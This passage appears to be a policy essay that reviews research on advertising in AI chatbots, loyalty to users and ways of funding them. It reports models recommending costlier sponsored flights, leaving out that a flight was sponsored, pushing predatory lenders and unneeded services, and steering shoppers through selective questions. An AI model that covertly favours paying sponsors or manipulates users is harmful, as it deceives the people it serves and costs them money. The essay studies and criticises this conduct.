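Claude was the least likely of the four to push the sponsored flight but the most likely to leave out that it was sponsored. Grok was the opposite on both, so ranking the models on a single measure would mislead a buyer.

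Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers, so fact-checking would not have flagged any of the answers. In their test with mathematics problems, all the models tried to solve the problem, but most sometimes also advertised a study service that the user no longer needed. GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender in 71% of trials in which the user's request made the loan relevant.

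Passengers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for those who seemed poor. To study this, Wu and colleagues fitted a model in which the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight are

α − β × (extra price / passenger's wealth) + γ × commission

α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, β its sensitivity to the passenger's cost and γ its sensitivity to the operator's income. An extra $400 is 40% of the wealth of someone with $1,000, but 0.4% for someone with $100,000. Most models responded to the passenger's cost, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Sensitivity to the passenger's cost spares some poorer passengers, but a rich passenger who pays $400 more for an equivalent flight still loses $400.

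View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on a travel blog, objects that models which favour sponsors when told to are only following instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. Its main point is right, since the study doesn't show that any chatbot in actual use steers its users. But the study does show how little an operator would need to do to make a chatbot favour sponsors, and the results barely changed when the researchers reworded the instructions.

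Telling a model to be loyal does not reliably solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more, in some cases over 90% of the time. A request from the user may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a short one removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, though harmful products remained a problem. But people will add such a request only if they suspect something, and most of the e-book readers suspected nothing.

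Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) varies the party a shopping agent acts for, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). The same model might work for a shopper in one app and for a shop in another. *Selective Elicitation* uses simulated shopping to study how an agent could steer people through its questions, for example by asking about style but never about budget. It also cautions that a model's choice of product does not measure what the product is worth to the person who gets it. This caution also applies to Wu and colleagues' results.

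### Advice that does not sell

Merchants have the opposite complaint. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched 279 first replies from conversations recorded between 2023 and 2025 in which people seemed to want help with a purchase. About 23% contained recommending phrases such as "best option", 39% contained qualifications such as "it depends", and none contained a phrase such as "add to cart" or "book a demo".

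Tannenbaum then gave GPT-5 nano five invented shopping scenarios. The model proposed a concrete next step in two of them as a general assistant and in all five as a sales representative. As a sales representative, it chose the clearly right product in only three scenarios, no more than as a general assistant, and some of its answers included offers that the product details did not support.

Tannenbaum's study can't establish much from five scenarios, and it counted phrases instead of measuring sales. He also works for a company linked to a rival sales chatbot, which gives him a reason to find that ChatGPT sells badly. But he argues that a general assistant's reluctance to sell may be good for buyers. An evaluator who scored each group separately, as Burke and colleagues recommend for recommender systems, could rate the same cautious answer high for the shopper and low for the seller. The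 e-book results suggest that the reluctance comes from how companies train and instruct these models, since the same kind of model was very persuasive when the researchers asked it to persuade.

### A duty of loyalty to users

Lawyers, doctors and trustees owe their clients a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty of loyalty that forbids them to profit at the client's expense without consent. Erickson (2026) points out in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that chatbots and their operators currently owe users no such duty. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers should count as fiduciaries when people use an assistant over a long period. Developers control how the assistant behaves, users can't check whether it serves their interests, and its attentive manner encourages people to rely on it.

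Lange derives four duties for the developer from this relationship. Loyalty governs what the developer trains the assistant to do, care requires it to watch for harm, candour requires it to tell users about important changes, and good faith governs how it uses its power to revise the assistant. The duties are stricter when the assistant is a companion or adviser than when it is a simple work tool.

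A developer can breach its duties without making anyone worse off. Proof that readers liked the books they were steered toward would therefore not excuse an operator that had steered them secretly.

A fiduciary with a conflict of interest must eliminate it, neutralise it or stop acting for the client. For a chatbot, eliminating the conflict would mean carrying no ads, neutralising it could mean preventing payment from influencing the answer, and stopping would mean declining to advise on that subject. Erickson would also accept disclosure in some cases. For example, a chatbot whose operator took money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asked about business loans. The test is whether a reasonable person would think the chatbot compromised.

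An assessor could test whether a chatbot is loyal to its users by asking it the same questions with and without a sponsor. Suppose it recommends a product in 200 of 1,000 answers when nobody is paying, and in 260 of 1,000 when the maker is. Payment has raised the rate by six percentage points, too much to put down to chance. The assessor doesn't need to decide which product is best, because a loyal adviser's recommendation shouldn't depend on who paid. The assessor should also check whether answers mention the sponsorship, and whether rich and poor users get the same treatment.

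Only the operator can switch real sponsorship on and off, so an outside assessor would need its cooperation or a law requiring it. The assessor would also have to see what the developer rewards in training, including any reward for time spent chatting or money earned from ads, because testing answers is not enough.

The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* addresses the possible objection that loyalty is too vague to build into software. It argues that if a company can't make its agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them. This argument is persuasive for an agent that spends people's money, but less so for one that answers trivia questions.

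Loyalty is harder to define when an assistant serves several parties. An airline's chatbot works for the airline as well as the passenger, and two users may want the last cheap seat. Lange's account deals with one user at a time and leaves conflicts between users for later work. In a report presented in Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, Sally Hubbard allows for an agent that works for a company if users understand that it does. This arrangement suits an airline's chatbot better than a general assistant that people treat as their own.

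A duty to users also leaves out everyone else. A perfectly loyal chatbot could help a landlord write a harsh but legal letter to a tenant, or take the user's side in a family quarrel. Erickson would let it refuse illegal or highly unethical requests, but the tenant would still have no claim on its loyalty. A fiduciary duty could therefore improve how chatbots treat their users without doing much for the public interest.

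### Labels, separation or subscriptions

The duty also raises the question of who pays for chatbots. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) argues that advertising helps keep a free version available to more than a billion people a week. In August, OpenAI's ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is less than a dollar a year per weekly user. That probably covers only part of the cost of the free service, but the revenue has grown fast. A ban on ads would hurt people who can't afford a subscription the most.

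Disclosure costs the least but leaves the conflict of interest in place. The experiments suggest that many people miss a label or don't act on it. Operators may also be tempted to make labels faint because clear ones can reduce trust, although lower trust is appropriate if the AI is less neutral. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which labelling a product that users had asked for made the AI seem less neutral.

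Keeping advertising separate from a chatbot's conversation has better support than labelling paid recommendations, and should matter more. Salvi and colleagues' chatbot influenced few people's choices when it only changed the order of the books, but many when it argued for the sponsored ones. However, changing the order of the books is not the same as showing an ad below an answer, and users have to trust the operator to maintain the separation as advertising becomes more important to its income.

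An ad-free subscription removes the advertiser for users who can pay. The operator still has reasons to keep subscribers talking, and it may earn commission on purchases. If it also offers a free plan with ads, it needs that plan to be unattractive enough that people will pay to leave it. *Monetizing Intelligence* treats this as the central problem in designing such plans.

A chatbot with no ads of its own can still pass on ads from the outside tools that many assistants now use to search or shop. Pouryousef and colleagues found paid content in some of these tools' results. It is still rare, with evidence of ads on 0.57% of the 101,363 tool servers they could examine. But only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads they checked had an explicit sponsored label, and the user sees that label only if the model repeats it. EU law requires online platforms to show users that an ad is an ad, who is behind it and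 why they are seeing it. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching this information to each paid result in a standard form, so that the app can display it regardless of what the model writes.
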